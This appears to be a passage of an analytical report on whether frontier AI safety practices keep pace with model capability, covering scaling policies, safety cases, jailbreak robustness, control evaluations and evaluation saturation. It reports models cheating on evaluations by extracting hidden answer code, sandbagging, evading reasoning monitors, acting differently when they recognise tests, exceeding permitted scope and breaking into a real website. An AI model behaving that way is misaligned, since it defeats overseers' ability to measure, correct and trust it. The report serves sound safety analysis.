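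Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which had reached version 3.4 by July, also argues that if one developer pauses while others carry on with weaker protections, the least careful developers will set the pace. It says this situation has not yet arisen but is likely enough to prepare for. The 2023 policy made an exception for an extreme emergency, such as a rogue state scaling up so recklessly that catastrophe was imminent. Otherwise, it held that danger from other companies' language models did not make it acceptable for Anthropic's to be dangerous.

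Anthropic still has a binding duty to delay in some cases, depending on what other companies do. If it has a highly capable model, or soon will, and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon develop one, it will delay as needed until it can argue strongly that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead. If all the competitors with such models have strong safety measures, it will delay until it matches them. The definition of "highly capable" is demanding. Either the models could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at competitive cost, or the rate of AI progress has doubled, plausibly because of automated research. Anthropic would also strongly consider pausing in other cases.

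The weakened hold matters more than the weakened thresholds to the claim that practices can keep pace, because without a hold, a developer can measure the shrinking margin accurately, publish the figure and carry on. Anthropic's reasons may be sound, and a promise it could not keep would have protected nobody. Still, it made the change before reaching the levels at which keeping the old promise would have become expensive, which suggests that cost pressure affects the commitment as well as the work.

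Rasmussen described a similar shift in American workplace law. Regulators needed six to ten years to write detailed rules, and by then the technology had changed, so lawmakers added a general duty to keep workplaces free of recognised hazards and left the details to employers. The public worried that the duty was too loose to enforce, and governments responded by making companies document and disclose how they met it. Anthropic has likewise replaced lists of required controls at future levels with a requirement for a "strong argument" that the risk is contained, and its Risk Reports provide the disclosure. But it has to get an outside review only when a report covers a highly capable model and has significant redactions, or when the trust that helps oversee the company asks for one.

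### Thresholds at other companies

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework tracks biological and chemical weapons, cybersecurity, and AI that improves itself, and sets two thresholds for each, High and Critical. A model reaches High when it could significantly increase the risk from existing routes to severe harm, and Critical when it could open an unprecedented route. In biology, High means giving a novice meaningful help in making a known threat, beyond what the tools available in 2021 offered. Critical means enabling an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat, or carrying out the whole process of making one without human intervention.

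At the High level, OpenAI must have safeguards that sufficiently reduce the risk before it deploys the model. At the Critical level, it must have them during development, whether or not it plans a release. An internal Safety Advisory Group recommends safeguards, the company's leadership can accept or reject its advice, and a committee of the board oversees the decision. In May, OpenAI (2026) called the framework the foundation of its approach. But by August it was preparing another version, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026).

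Google DeepMind traces the main foreseeable ways in which a model could cause severe harm and asks what minimum set of capabilities the model would need. Those capabilities define a Critical Capability Level, at which a model without mitigations may pose a heightened risk. Version 3.0 of its framework has such levels for misuse, machine learning research, and misalignment. This method produces no threshold for a path to harm that nobody has identified.

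METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) compares the policies of these companies with nine others. All twelve describe safeguards for deployment, some form of accountability and a way of updating the policy, and eleven cover the security of model weights. Fewer contain the parts needed for practices to keep pace with capability. Nine set capability thresholds, nine specify when or how often to test, and nine give conditions for halting deployment. Eight give conditions for halting development, and only seven commit to bringing out a model's full capability during tests. METR completed the comparison in December 2025, when version 2.2 of Anthropic's policy was still in force. The comparison covers written policies, so it cannot show what staff do.

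Law has begun to reinforce the design. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, which METR also covers, calls for signatories to define measurable risk tiers, including at least one the model has not yet reached, so those that follow it always have another threshold to prepare for.

### A loop is only as good as its measurements

Conditional commitments depend on measuring what a model can do, which is difficult, and Rasmussen wrote that "no control system will perform better than its measuring channel". The case that a model below a threshold is safe is usually that it lacks the ability to do the harm. To support this, testers must set harder and harder tasks until the model fails. Painter warned in early 2025 that such tasks were becoming hard to devise. METR had spent months designing research problems that took human experts a full working day, and models already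 did about as well on them as the experts had in their first two hours.

A year later Anthropic had this trouble with its own thresholds. In February 2026 it concluded that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed its threshold for automating AI research, but said that ruling this out was getting harder and required more subjective judgement than it would like. It began writing separate reports on the risk of sabotage by its models so that it would not rely on that judgement alone.

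When a developer can no longer show that a model is below the threshold, it can apply the stronger safeguards as a precaution. Anthropic says it has done this. If the model proves less capable than feared, the company has spent money and perhaps blocked some harmless requests. The burden is far greater when the required safeguard does not exist yet, because the only cautious option is then to stop. It also depends on the size of the company. Painter mentions a developer with fewer than 30 employees that might have to halt its research and put everyone to work on security.

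He suggests that future conditions could use other signals, such as how widely people use a model or what incidents they report, and that developers should prepare to argue that a model is safe because of monitoring and control, not because it is incapable of harm. Either change would make the loop depend less on finding tasks that a model cannot do. But both depend on data from models already in use, so the warning would come later.

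### Safety cases that lapse

In a safety case, the developer argues that the model, its safeguards and its use are safe when taken together. A safety case can help as rising capability changes which practices are safe, provided it lists the assumptions it depends on and is no longer treated as valid when one of them fails. Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026), in *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, call the debate about safety cases for frontier AI "nascent".

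Rasmussen described how this works in chemical and nuclear plants. Before a plant opens, engineers predict its accident risk, and society accepts the design if the predicted risk is low enough. The assumptions behind the prediction, such as the failure rate of each barrier, then become specifications for running the plant. He insisted that the engineers state every assumption explicitly. Staff could then use data collected during operation to keep a "live" risk analysis. He thought this would be much simpler than the original analysis because nobody would have to predict how operators and managers would behave.

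Suppose a frontier developer argues that an AI agent is safe for internal use because it fails a set of network intrusion tests, because a monitor catches 99 per cent of the harmful acts that testers plant, and because no task runs for more than an hour without human review. If the next model passes the intrusion tests, the argument no longer holds, even though the monitor and the review have not changed. An auditor who checked the new model against these assumptions would immediately see that the first is false.

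*Dynamic safety cases for frontier AI*, a 2024 proposal, would partly automate this comparison. It draws on practice in self-driving cars and links claims in the safety case to indicators that the developer tracks over time. When an indicator moves outside its expected range, the system shows which parts of the argument need revision. This should help developers respond faster, although people still have to judge whether the revised argument holds.

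In September 2026 OpenAI proposed requiring a safety case before a frontier training run continues. The developer would have to make that case before the more capable model existed, using evidence from smaller models or from earlier in the run. OpenAI had taken a step in this direction in August, when it kept its largest planned run on hold while it studied how models behaved in smaller runs. Evidence from smaller models applies to a larger one only if behaviour carries over between sizes, and the safety case would need to include that assumption.

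A failed assumption can make a safety case lapse only if somebody has written the assumption down and can check it. Rasmussen recommended predictive analysis for plants with well-defined hazards, whose fixed structure limits the ways an accident can unfold. For less structured work, he thought it needed further research. An AI agent with access to a company's code has no comparable structure, and each generation may find a route to harm that the previous one could not have taken. Safety cases are therefore better suited to known dangers that grow than to new ones.

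### Releasing in steps

Iterative deployment is an alternative way to keep pace that does not require anyone to locate the boundary in advance. The developer finds and corrects faults at each stage of a release before widening access or building the next model. Supporters can argue that no test team will imagine everything that millions of users try, so real use reveals failures that evaluation would miss. Small steps also keep most surprises small, as they do in Cook and Rasmussen's stable high-risk systems.

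OpenAI's experience with a long-running model supports part of the argument. After the model took unwanted actions inside the company, OpenAI built tests from those incidents and found that better test results led to safer behaviour in real use. Before restoring access, OpenAI replayed a small set of the earlier cases with new monitoring, which caught considerably more of the unwanted actions and missed only some that the company judged low in severity. Staff could not have written these tests beforehand because they did not know the model would behave this way.

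Industries have long improved safety this way. Rasmussen observed that society manages aircraft crashes, train collisions and hotel fires largely by studying the latest major accident and improving the design. He put systems such as nuclear plants in a separate category. An accident at one could be so large that the acceptable time between accidents is too long for anyone to learn from past ones, so he argued that engineers have to rely on prediction.

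A staged release can miss failures that are rare relative to the number of tasks it covers. If a model fails independently in a share p of its tasks, the chance of seeing no failures in n tasks is (1 − p)ⁿ, or approximately e^(−pn), which falls below 5 per cent only when p exceeds about 3/n. A trial of 10,000 tasks without a failure therefore rules out, with 95 per cent confidence, only failure rates above about 3 in 10,000. At a million tasks a day, a rate just below that would produce almost 300 failures daily. If each failure deletes somebody's file, the developer will soon hear about it and can fix the problem. But if a single failure could kill thousands of people, and society would tolerate no more than one in 100 million tasks, the developer would need about 300 million tasks without a failure to be comparably confident that the model met that limit.

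Developers can learn from a failure only if people survive it and developers notice it. Near misses help, because when a model escapes a test environment and does little damage, developers have a warning about models that could do more. But some harms have no early signs. Someone who uses a model to plan a biological attack may need months to carry it out, and by then the developer may have released the model to everyone and trained its successor.

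## The view that capability does not shrink the safe region

Conditional commitments are needed only if stronger models need stronger safeguards. Someone who rejects that premise can agree that models are improving quickly and still deny that an accident is becoming more likely at a developer whose safety practices stay the same. More capable AI may protect people as much as it endangers them, or the danger may depend more on how people deploy a model than on what it can do. A critic can also point out that the safety boundary depends on a judgement about which risks are acceptable, and argue that this judgement is what has changed.

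### Defences that improve with the models

Many abilities that help an attacker also help a defender. A program's owner can use a model to find and repair the program's flaws before anyone exploits them. A model that understands a disguised request for help with a weapon should also be better at filtering out such requests. If these gains match or exceed the added danger, the safe region stays the same size or grows.

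Anthropic relied partly on this reasoning when it shared Mythos Preview with selected customers. In the system card, Anthropic judged that the model's benefits, "especially in defensive cybersecurity", justified risks that seemed manageable. But after a model finds a flaw, somebody has to write the fix and every owner of the software has to install it, and an attacker can exploit the flaw if even one owner is late. Most of the benefit also goes to those owners. The AI developer's own systems become safer only if the developer also finds and fixes the flaws in them.

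The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, which covers systems released up to October 2025, compares the misuse filters of two leading systems released six months apart. The institute's experts tried to find a universal jailbreak for each, an attack that gets a model to answer a wide range of forbidden requests. For requests about biological misuse, they needed 10 minutes with the first system and more than 7 hours with the second, about 40 times as much effort. A publicly known attack worked on the first, but they had to invent one for the second. The institute expects a novice would need far longer.

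The experts still jailbroke both systems, as they had every other system they tested. The jailbroken systems' answers were nearly as accurate as those of a similar model with no safeguards. Biological misuse is one of the most heavily defended areas, and the institute often found it much easier to get answers to other kinds of forbidden request. Basic attacks worked on some recent systems. When a developer publishes a model's weights, users can easily remove its refusal training and switch off any filters.

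If capability itself strengthened defences, more capable models should be harder to attack. The institute compared models' scores on a standard test of scientific knowledge with how often attacks from a public competition succeeded against them. The correlation was weak (R² = 0.097), so differences in capability accounted for less than a tenth of the variation in robustness. The institute attributes the strength of safeguards mostly to the effort companies put into them, and notes that a more capable system can even be easier to attack if its defences stay the same. The fortyfold gain followed new layers of training and monitoring and a more active search for jailbreaks, so it is good evidence that practices can improve, but not that unchanged practices stay safe.

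Even strong safeguards on the leading models may only delay wide access to a dangerous ability. Building a system with a given ability gets cheaper every year, so other developers will eventually build one, and some of them will not safeguard it. The institute calls the time before this happens an adaptation buffer, which governments and companies can use to prepare. It reports that open systems trail the best closed ones by four to eight months. If that gap persists, the delay may be less than a year.

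### AI that does safety research

Safeguards would depend less on human effort if AI could do the research behind them. Chen, Wen and Kirchner tested this in *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* (2026), during a fellowship programme at Anthropic. They chose ten kinds of model misbehaviour, including deception, agreeing with a user's mistaken beliefs, and revealing private information. For each, five AI agents built on Claude Opus 4.8 worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. Each agent read earlier research, proposed a training method, spent about 30 minutes training a small open model on one chip, and sent the result to a separate evaluator. It then used the evaluator's score to plan its next attempt.

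The score was the share of the distance to a perfect result that the method had closed:

closed = (score after training − score before) / (1 − score before)

A model that improved from 0.4 to 0.7 would have closed half the distance to 1.0. Chen and colleagues used three to five tests for each failure and combined the scores with a geometric mean. This mean is zero if any test shows no improvement, so an agent could not succeed by excelling at one test and neglecting the others. The agents never saw the test questions and were not allowed to copy good behaviour from a stronger model. The evaluator also rejected any method that clearly damaged the target model's mathematics, general knowledge or ability to follow instructions.

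The agents found methods that reduced all ten failures. According to Anthropic's summary, they closed between 26 and 96 per cent of the distance. The best methods also worked on a test the agents had not been told about, and on models up to 4.7 times as large as the originals. Chen and colleagues asked 28 experienced safety researchers to propose methods for seven of the failures, and the agents' best method beat the best human idea on each. The comparison favours the agents, because the people could not try out and revise their ideas. The agents' result was also the best of roughly 150 attempts, so some of it was luck.

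In a second experiment, Claude Sonnet 5 created training data for an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, a stronger model that had not yet been through most of Anthropic's alignment training. This is closer to what a developer would need, since each new model is likely to be more capable than the one that helps train it. In about 60 hours, Sonnet 5 tried more than 50 solutions and closed 65 per cent of the gap to a perfect score, compared with 72 per cent for the released Opus 4.8. Sonnet 5 had been optimising for the same automated audit that produced these figures, so they may overstate its success.

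The agents could work only on failures that somebody had already learned to measure. The check for damaged abilities could reliably detect only drops of more than about 11 to 13 points. The best method for each of the ten failures therefore passed, even though instruction-following scores fell in all ten cases, by 9.5 to 12 points in five of them. A monitor found cheating in 39 of the 1,601 attempts. In most of these, the agent had rerun the same method hoping to get a better score by chance. None of the 39 became a reported result.

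Chen and colleagues also warn that alignment "may improve more slowly than capability". An agent can try hundreds of ideas if each takes half an hour to test, but some failures may appear only when a model works for days, and each test of a remedy would then take days too. Feedback on capability is easier to get. If Chen and colleagues are right, automated research would speed up both alignment and capability, but the gap between them could still grow.

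### How far the rate of failure must fall

Better training can offset greater capability only if it makes harmful attempts rare enough. Risk is N × p × (1 − c) × H, where N is the number of tasks, p is the rate of harmful attempts per task, c is the share of those attempts that the monitor catches, and H is the harm from each missed attempt. If changes in N, c and H together multiply risk by k, p must fall to 1/k of its old value to keep risk level. For the hypothetical old model, p was one in 100,000 and c was 99 per cent.

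| Changes with the new model | Increase in risk if p stays the same | Rate needed to keep risk level | Trial tasks needed to show this |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each missed attempt does 3 times the harm | 3 times | 1 in 300,000 | 900,000 |
| The monitor also catches only 95 per cent | 15 times | 1 in 1.5 million | 4.5 million |
| Customers also assign twice as many tasks | 30 times | 1 in 3 million | 9 million |

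The last column shows how many tasks a developer would need to observe, as in a staged release, without a harmful attempt to establish the new rate with 95 per cent confidence, assuming staff would notice every attempt. So even if training had made the model 30 times safer per task, a developer could not confirm this from a pilot of a few hundred thousand tasks.

Anthropic thought risk had grown with Mythos Preview, even though the model's behaviour had improved. In Anthropic's tests, behaviours related to deception fell by more than half compared with Claude Opus 4.6. A fall of half would offset a doubling of everything else in the formula. Besides the greater harm from each failure, which raises H, the system card gives two reasons why risk grew. A more capable model uses complex tools in ways that ordinary users find harder to follow, so casual oversight catches less and c falls. People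 also have reason to give it more autonomy and watch it less closely, which can make all of these factors worse. The card does not measure total risk, so the claim that it grew is Anthropic's judgement, but the example still refutes the idea that a better-behaved model must be safer.

### When deployment matters more than the model

Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor deny that a model's capability determines how dangerous it is. Their essay *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) compares AI to electricity and the internet, which changed society greatly but over decades. A new model may appear in months, but companies must then build products on it, and workers, firms and regulators must change how they operate. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that this last stage limits how quickly AI changes society, especially where mistakes have serious consequences, and that society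 therefore has time to adjust.

Narayanan and Kapoor also distinguish capability from power, which they define as the ability to change the world. A model gains power from the access people give it. Engineers already know many ways to limit that power, such as granting a program only the permissions it needs, monitoring it, and building in a means of shutting it down. On misuse, they argue that a model often lacks the context to tell harmful requests from harmless ones. For example, a request for a persuasive email may not show whether the email is for marketing or for fraud. They would therefore put most defences downstream of the model, such as in email filters, and would rather make society resilient than restrict who can have powerful models.

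This is a serious objection to treating a capability score as a measure of risk. A model that can break into computer networks poses little danger of doing so if it runs on an isolated machine and a few trusted researchers read its answers. But suppose a developer could safely give last year's model access to its whole codebase and must keep this year's model on an isolated machine for the same level of risk. Both arrangements may be safe, but the developer now has fewer safe ways of working. In Rasmussen's terms, the boundary has moved inward, and the developer has stayed inside it by changing its practice.

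Capability also affects how people deploy AI. According to the Mythos Preview system card, Anthropic's staff found the model so reliable that they came to use it broadly, often with more access and less human involvement than they had given earlier models. This change took months at most. Slow adoption by hospitals or banks would not have limited the risk, because the developer itself was using the model. A model can even do harm before anyone deploys it, as when the model that Irregular was testing for OpenAI broke into a real website. The UK AI Security Institute finds that people outside AI companies increasingly entrust AI agents with high-stakes activities such as transferring assets, though this does not show how fast whole industries will change.

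Narayanan and Kapoor have since limited their claim. Later in 2025 they wrote an article with the team behind *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI overtakes people within a few years. The two groups agreed that AI would be a normal technology until it reached strong general intelligence, roughly the ability to match people at nearly everything. They also agreed that such a system would not be normal if it were developed and deployed soon. They disagree mainly about how soon to expect it. The essay's argument is therefore strongest for models that still depend on people to put their abilities to use, and is less reassuring about systems that can do that work themselves.

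### Using up the margin

Even if a defence widens the margin, Rasmussen expected people to use up the extra room, and he mentions radar and anti-lock brakes. A driver who trusts anti-lock brakes may drive faster or follow the car ahead more closely, and get to work sooner with the same chance of a crash.

An improvement can also leave a system less safe than before. Rasmussen argued that once people have adapted, safety depends on how well they can recover after a mistake. Recovery becomes harder if the improvement has also narrowed the zone in which it is possible, or made the loss of control more abrupt. For example, a developer's coding agent might make so few mistakes that engineers stop reading its changes. After a year they may no longer know the code well enough to undo a bad change quickly, so although the agent fails less often, each failure lasts longer and spreads further.

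Hospitals faced the same problem when they adopted computers. Enthusiasts for information technology in health care believed it would move the safety boundary outward, but Cook and Rasmussen replied that creep in the marginal boundary might offset the gain. If new software catches more prescribing errors, for example, managers can treat a busier ward as normal. Cook and Rasmussen cited a "law of stretched systems", attributed to Hirschhorn, that people respond to any improvement by pushing the system back to the limit of its capacity.

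Cook and Rasmussen also worried that because software links parts of a hospital that used to work separately, one fault can suddenly move the whole hospital toward the boundary. Software may also stop staff from backing away from danger as they once could, an effect Cook and Rasmussen saw in some systems that use bar codes to control medication. AI agents that share tools and permissions across a company could have similar effects.

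Neither paper measures how much of a widened margin people use up, so neither shows that people cancel out every improvement. Cook and Rasmussen point out that commercial aviation introduces new information technology with great care. Frontier developers face strong pressure to use up the margin because much of a new model's value comes from its greater autonomy. When staff hand over more work because a new model behaves better, N rises, and the improvement in p leads to more output instead of more safety.

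### Who decides what is acceptable

Where the safety boundary lies depends partly on how much risk people will accept. Khlaaf and Myers West (2025), in *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security*, argue that AI companies and AI safety organisations have taken over the decision about how much risk is acceptable and promoted weaker standards. Both work at the AI Now Institute, and their main concern is the use of AI in weapons, military decisions and critical infrastructure.

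They start from Chauncey Starr, a nuclear engineer who helped found the formal analysis of risk. Starr separated measuring a risk from deciding to accept it. He thought that experts can measure risks, but that in a democracy their role ends there, because the decision to accept a risk depends on public values. He did propose numbers for society to consider, including an upper limit for nuclear power of about 100 deaths per million people per year, roughly the risk people already accept in daily life.

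In a country of ten million people, such a limit would allow a hazard that kills 1,000 people every year. It would also allow a hazard with a one in 1,000 chance each year of killing a million people, because each resident would face the same yearly chance of death. Because the limit doesn't account for how many people could die at once, risk analysts distinguish individual risk, the chance that a given person dies, from societal risk, the chance of an event that kills many people at once. The catastrophes that frontier developers say they worry about are mostly societal risks. Khlaaf and Myers West report Starr's view that democracies weigh both kinds of risk, while autocracies and armed forces lean too heavily on societal risk to protect the regime.

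No public body has settled such limits for AI. Khlaaf and Myers West argue that, in their absence, developers and safety organisations have used talk of an arms race with China and speculative threats to human existence to justify faster adoption at a lower standard of safety. They call part of this "safety revisionism", which means loosening the meaning of engineering terms such as "safety case" and "red-teaming" so that unverifiable claims look like proper assurance. They also reject average human performance as a standard for AI in defence, because AI systems fail differently and less predictably than people.

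If they are right, a developer's stated margin can be misleading. Suppose the risk from its models becomes 7.5 times as high while the company raises the level of risk it will accept tenfold. By its own standard, the company now has a larger margin than before, although everyone exposed to the models faces 7.5 times the danger. The change in standard hides the effect of capability, so the objection doesn't show that stronger models leave risk unchanged. Under any fixed standard, whoever chose it, the margin shrinks if the risk rises.

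Khlaaf and Myers West argue that safety standards have weakened, using nuclear and defence engineering as their baseline because AI never had an agreed standard of its own. That baseline is reasonable for AI that helps select military targets, but harder to apply to a general-purpose model with thousands of uses. Their criticism of safety organisations is also inconsistent with some of the record, because groups such as METR have pressed companies to adopt stronger safeguards and conditions for halting development. The criticism applies better to Anthropic's 2026 policy, which makes part of the company's duty to delay depend on what its competitors do. If a company published its limit as a number before testing its next model, outsiders could much more easily notice any later increase.

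## Do tests made for weaker models still work on stronger ones?

A published limit on risk is useful only if tests can show whether a model has reached it. For several years the tests did not need to be precise, because models failed even the easy ones. A model that could not pass a biology quiz, for example, could hardly help anyone build a biological weapon. In Transformer's *The way we evaluate AI model safety might be about to break*, Lawrence Chan, then a researcher at METR, explains that developers relied implicitly on the reasoning that a model unable to do something dangerous was safe to release.

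Someone who cannot do basic biology cannot make a biological weapon, but most people who can do basic biology cannot make one either. So when a model passes the quiz, the developer learns little about whether the model is dangerous and loses its reason for thinking the release is safe. Even if the developer keeps giving new models the same quiz, the results no longer help it decide whether to release them.

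Models reached that point quickly. GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions that a web search cannot answer, came out in 2023, and models matched human performance within a year. LAB-Bench, a test of practical biology, came out in July 2024. By September, OpenAI's o1-preview scored 75 per cent on its section on correcting laboratory instructions, against about 79 per cent for human experts with internet access. OpenAI used both tests to judge biological risk, and Anthropic used GPQA. Buck Shlegeris of Redwood Research, which studies how to control untrustworthy AI systems, predicted that arguments that a model is safe because it lacks dangerous abilities would fail within a year.

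### A test score as a lower bound

Even while models were failing these tests, the failures were weaker evidence of inability than they seemed. Barnett and Thiergart (2024) argue in *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* that a test can establish only a lower bound on capability. Completing a task shows that a model has the ability, but failing may only mean that the testers didn't find the right way to ask.

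The main example concerns buffer overflows, a common type of software flaw. In the first published test, GPT-4 Turbo exploited only 5 per cent of them. Other researchers then gave the same model better scaffolding, the software that supplies a model with tools and manages its work. With it, the model exploited 71 per cent on the first attempt and all of them when allowed several. Nobody had retrained the model, so anyone who took the first figure as its limit would have underestimated it by at least a factor of 14.

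How much a missed ability matters depends on the threat. To judge misuse, testers only have to be better than attackers at getting dangerous work out of a model. They may have advantages, such as a version without refusal training, but they lose these if someone steals the weights, and they may never match a hostile state's specialists. A model acting on its own is harder to assess, because it may use abilities that no tester found. It might also do badly on tests on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging. Testers can sometimes counter this by training the model on correct answers, but they have no correct answers for an attack that nobody has thought of.

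Barnett and Thiergart also doubt that warning signs will always appear before a dangerous ability does. Anthropic's original sixfold buffer assumed that a model would show some milder ability well before the dangerous one, but one improvement in training might produce both at once.

They conclude that these limits are unavoidable as long as testers infer capability from observed behaviour. That is right if a developer needs proof, but most safety decisions rest on weaker evidence. A model's failure is stronger evidence of inability when skilled people have spent months trying to elicit the ability than when they have spent an afternoon. A developer could therefore still use an inability argument if it reported how hard its testers had tried, but the argument would fail once the model succeeded.

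### Claims that rest on safeguards

A developer can also argue that a model is safe despite its dangerous abilities. Stein-Perlman (2025) reports in *AI companies have started saying safeguards are load-bearing* that the leading American developers began to do this in 2025. Anthropic did so with Claude Opus 4 in May, OpenAI with ChatGPT Agent in July, and Google DeepMind and xAI in August. Each said that its best model might substantially help extremists, though not states, to make biological weapons. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had claimed that their previous models lacked such abilities, but Stein-Perlman thinks they never showed this.

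To support the new claim, a developer has to show instead that extremists cannot get dangerous help through its service or steal the weights. On the first point, Stein-Perlman found decent evidence from OpenAI and especially Anthropic that their filters were robust, although he thought neither had made a complete safety case. Google DeepMind had published almost nothing about its filters. xAI had not explained what its filters were, and its model did not refuse direct requests about making the nerve agent sarin. He allows that xAI may have intended narrow safeguards that work well within their limits.

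Redwood Research has developed another kind of test, the control evaluation, for models that might cause harm on their own. Its researchers assume that the model is trying to defeat the safety measures, and check whether it could. People invent strategies the model might use, and the researchers test whether it can carry them out. Shlegeris compares this approach to a bank, which expects a few dishonest tellers and organises its work so that they cannot easily steal.

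Tests of safeguards have the same weakness as tests of capability. Unskilled testers will make a dangerous model look incapable and a poor filter look strong, and both mistakes make a model seem safer to release than it is. The UK AI Security Institute's experts took seven hours to break a company's misuse filters, but a better attacker might need less time. Likewise, a control evaluation covers only the strategies that people have thought of, and a stronger model may find others.

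The argument that AI systems are safe because they lack the ability to cause harm held up longer for the danger that they might automate AI research or copy themselves beyond human control. In late 2025, METR judged that GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, an OpenAI coding model, was a low-risk improvement in these respects. METR's reasons included that OpenAI had made no risky changes in how it built and trained the model, and that the model succeeded about half the time on software tasks that take a person 2 hours and 42 minutes.

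A year later, OpenAI could no longer rely on its models being too weak to meet its High threshold for AI self-improvement. *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, a post by the blogger thezvi, quotes the system card for GPT-6.2 Astra, the first model OpenAI has released that meets that threshold. OpenAI also rates the model Critical for cybersecurity and High for biological and chemical weapons, so the release depends on safeguards in every area the company tracks. One safeguard is a monitor that reads the model's written reasoning, but in some of OpenAI's tests GPT-6.2 Astra was better at evading such monitoring than GPT-6 Astra had been. OpenAI therefore needs this safeguard more than before, even though it has become less reliable, at least in those tests.

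### When a model outgrows the scale

METR's best-known measure of capability is the time horizon. METR collects software tasks, estimates how long a skilled person needs for each, and records which ones a model can complete. It then fits a logistic curve to the results, which can be written as

P(t) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^b)

Here t is the time a person needs to complete a task, P(t) is the model's chance of success on it, and b describes how quickly that chance falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the chance is one half, so h is the 50 per cent time horizon. This horizon measures the difficulty of the tasks the model can do, and the model usually finishes them much faster than a person.

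To estimate h, METR needs tasks that the model often fails. Suppose, with an invented value of b = 1, that one model has a horizon of 50 hours and another of 200. On a 16-hour task, the first would succeed about 76 per cent of the time and the second about 93 per cent. On five such tasks, the second model would complete, on average, less than one more than the first, although its horizon is four times as long. METR runs every task six times, but repeated runs add little information when they all have the same result. On tasks of about 90 minutes to three hours, GPT-5 succeeded every time on roughly a third and failed every time on another third.

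In January 2026, METR (2026) enlarged its suite from 170 tasks to 228 to keep up with stronger models, and the number of tasks that take a person eight hours or longer rose from 14 to 31. By early March, Cotra (2026), who works at METR, was calling the suite nearly saturated in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*. She reported a horizon of about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. For many of the longest tasks, METR had only an estimate of how long a person would take. On 8 May, METR added a warning to *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. Only five of the 228 tasks took a person that long.

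A horizon near the top of the scale can also be too high. In March, METR (2026) estimated that correcting for errors in the task times might reduce the horizons of frontier models by about 30 per cent, though it could not rule out a reduction of anywhere from zero to 60 per cent. So while the tasks a model has completed set a lower bound on what it can do, the horizon calculated from them is only an estimate.

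Cheating made the measurement even harder. In June, METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and detected cheating more often than in any other public model it had tested with the same basic scaffolding. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that set out the expected answer. METR calculated the horizon in three ways.

| Treatment of cheating | 50 per cent time horizon | 95 per cent confidence interval |
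|---|---|---|
| Count it as failure (METR's usual method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard those attempts | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count it as success | over 270 hours | not given |

Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn't measure it* points out that the highest figure is nearly seven weeks of full-time work. That interval is so wide because discarding the attempts left METR with no data on several of its most informative long tasks. METR did not consider any of the figures robust.

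METR still concluded that GPT-5.6 Sol could not fully automate AI research. It relied on the long-term trend in capabilities and on other test scores that OpenAI had shared. The conclusion may well be correct, but a trend is poor evidence about a model that might depart from it. METR's confidentiality agreement also required OpenAI to approve the published account. METR did not change its conclusions as a result, but warned readers not to treat the evaluation as formal oversight.

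In November METR extended its test suite. The update includes tasks that would take people far longer than the old ones, as well as more open-ended tasks, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) presents the new results, and its title adds that capabilities are "getting harder to measure". Faisal's *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (2026) relays a report that GPT-6 Astra and other recent models can now finish tasks that take a person about a working week.

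Some critics think such figures exaggerate what models can do. Naam argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that benchmarks favour tidy tasks that a computer can mark, while real work is messier. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* supports him. In October, the company's agents completed 46 per cent of its research tasks that would take a person two to four hours and 35 per cent of those that would take four to eight, up from 23 and 13 per cent in March. These rates are still far below what a time horizon of a working week would suggest.

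Naam's objection is a good reason to doubt that AI will soon automate research, but a weaker reason to dismiss the danger of hacking. An attempt to break into a computer either works or fails, much like the tasks models do best, so the benchmark may be a better guide to that danger than to the automation of research.

### Models that recognise a test

Harder tasks do not help if a model behaves differently when it recognises that it is being tested. OpenAI and Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, measured this recognition, called evaluation awareness, in 2025. During one experimental OpenAI training run, the measured rate rose from 2 per cent to 20.6 per cent.

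Results from 2026 are similar. METR observed that GPT-5.6 Sol reasoned about the evaluation environment and showed substantial awareness of its situation. According to the system card quoted by thezvi, GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of evaluation awareness than GPT-6 Astra. These findings come from different tests, so they cannot be combined into a single trend. They also depend on visible signs, and a model may recognise a test without revealing it.

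A simple calculation shows how awareness can distort a safety result. Suppose a model would misbehave in a share r of real tasks, recognises a share a of tests, and behaves perfectly whenever it recognises one. The testers will then observe

observed rate = r × (1 − a)

Suppose a model misbehaves 1 per cent of the time when it doesn't recognise a test, and never when it does. If it recognises 20 per cent of tests, its developer will see misbehaviour in 0.8 per cent of them. If the next model is no better behaved but recognises 90 per cent, the developer will see 0.1 per cent and report a false eightfold improvement. Real models are less consistent, and recognising a test need not change what a model does. GPT-5.6 Sol, for example, reasoned about its evaluation and still cheated openly.

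METR found that openness reassuring because, if OpenAI could detect cheating and concealment, it would probably also detect more dangerous tendencies, such as systematic attempts to gain power. METR added that it might worry more if future models misbehaved much less, because they might have learned to avoid detection.

OpenAI reported a large improvement of this kind within months. It had built a test of whether a model facing a difficult or impossible task would go beyond its permitted scope. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports that GPT-5.6 Sol did so 48 per cent of the time without its production safeguards, and that GPT-6 Astra never did. Better training is a plausible explanation, since OpenAI was trying to fix this fault, but a model that recognised the test could have produced the same score. Observing GPT-6 Astra in ordinary use would help to distinguish between these explanations.

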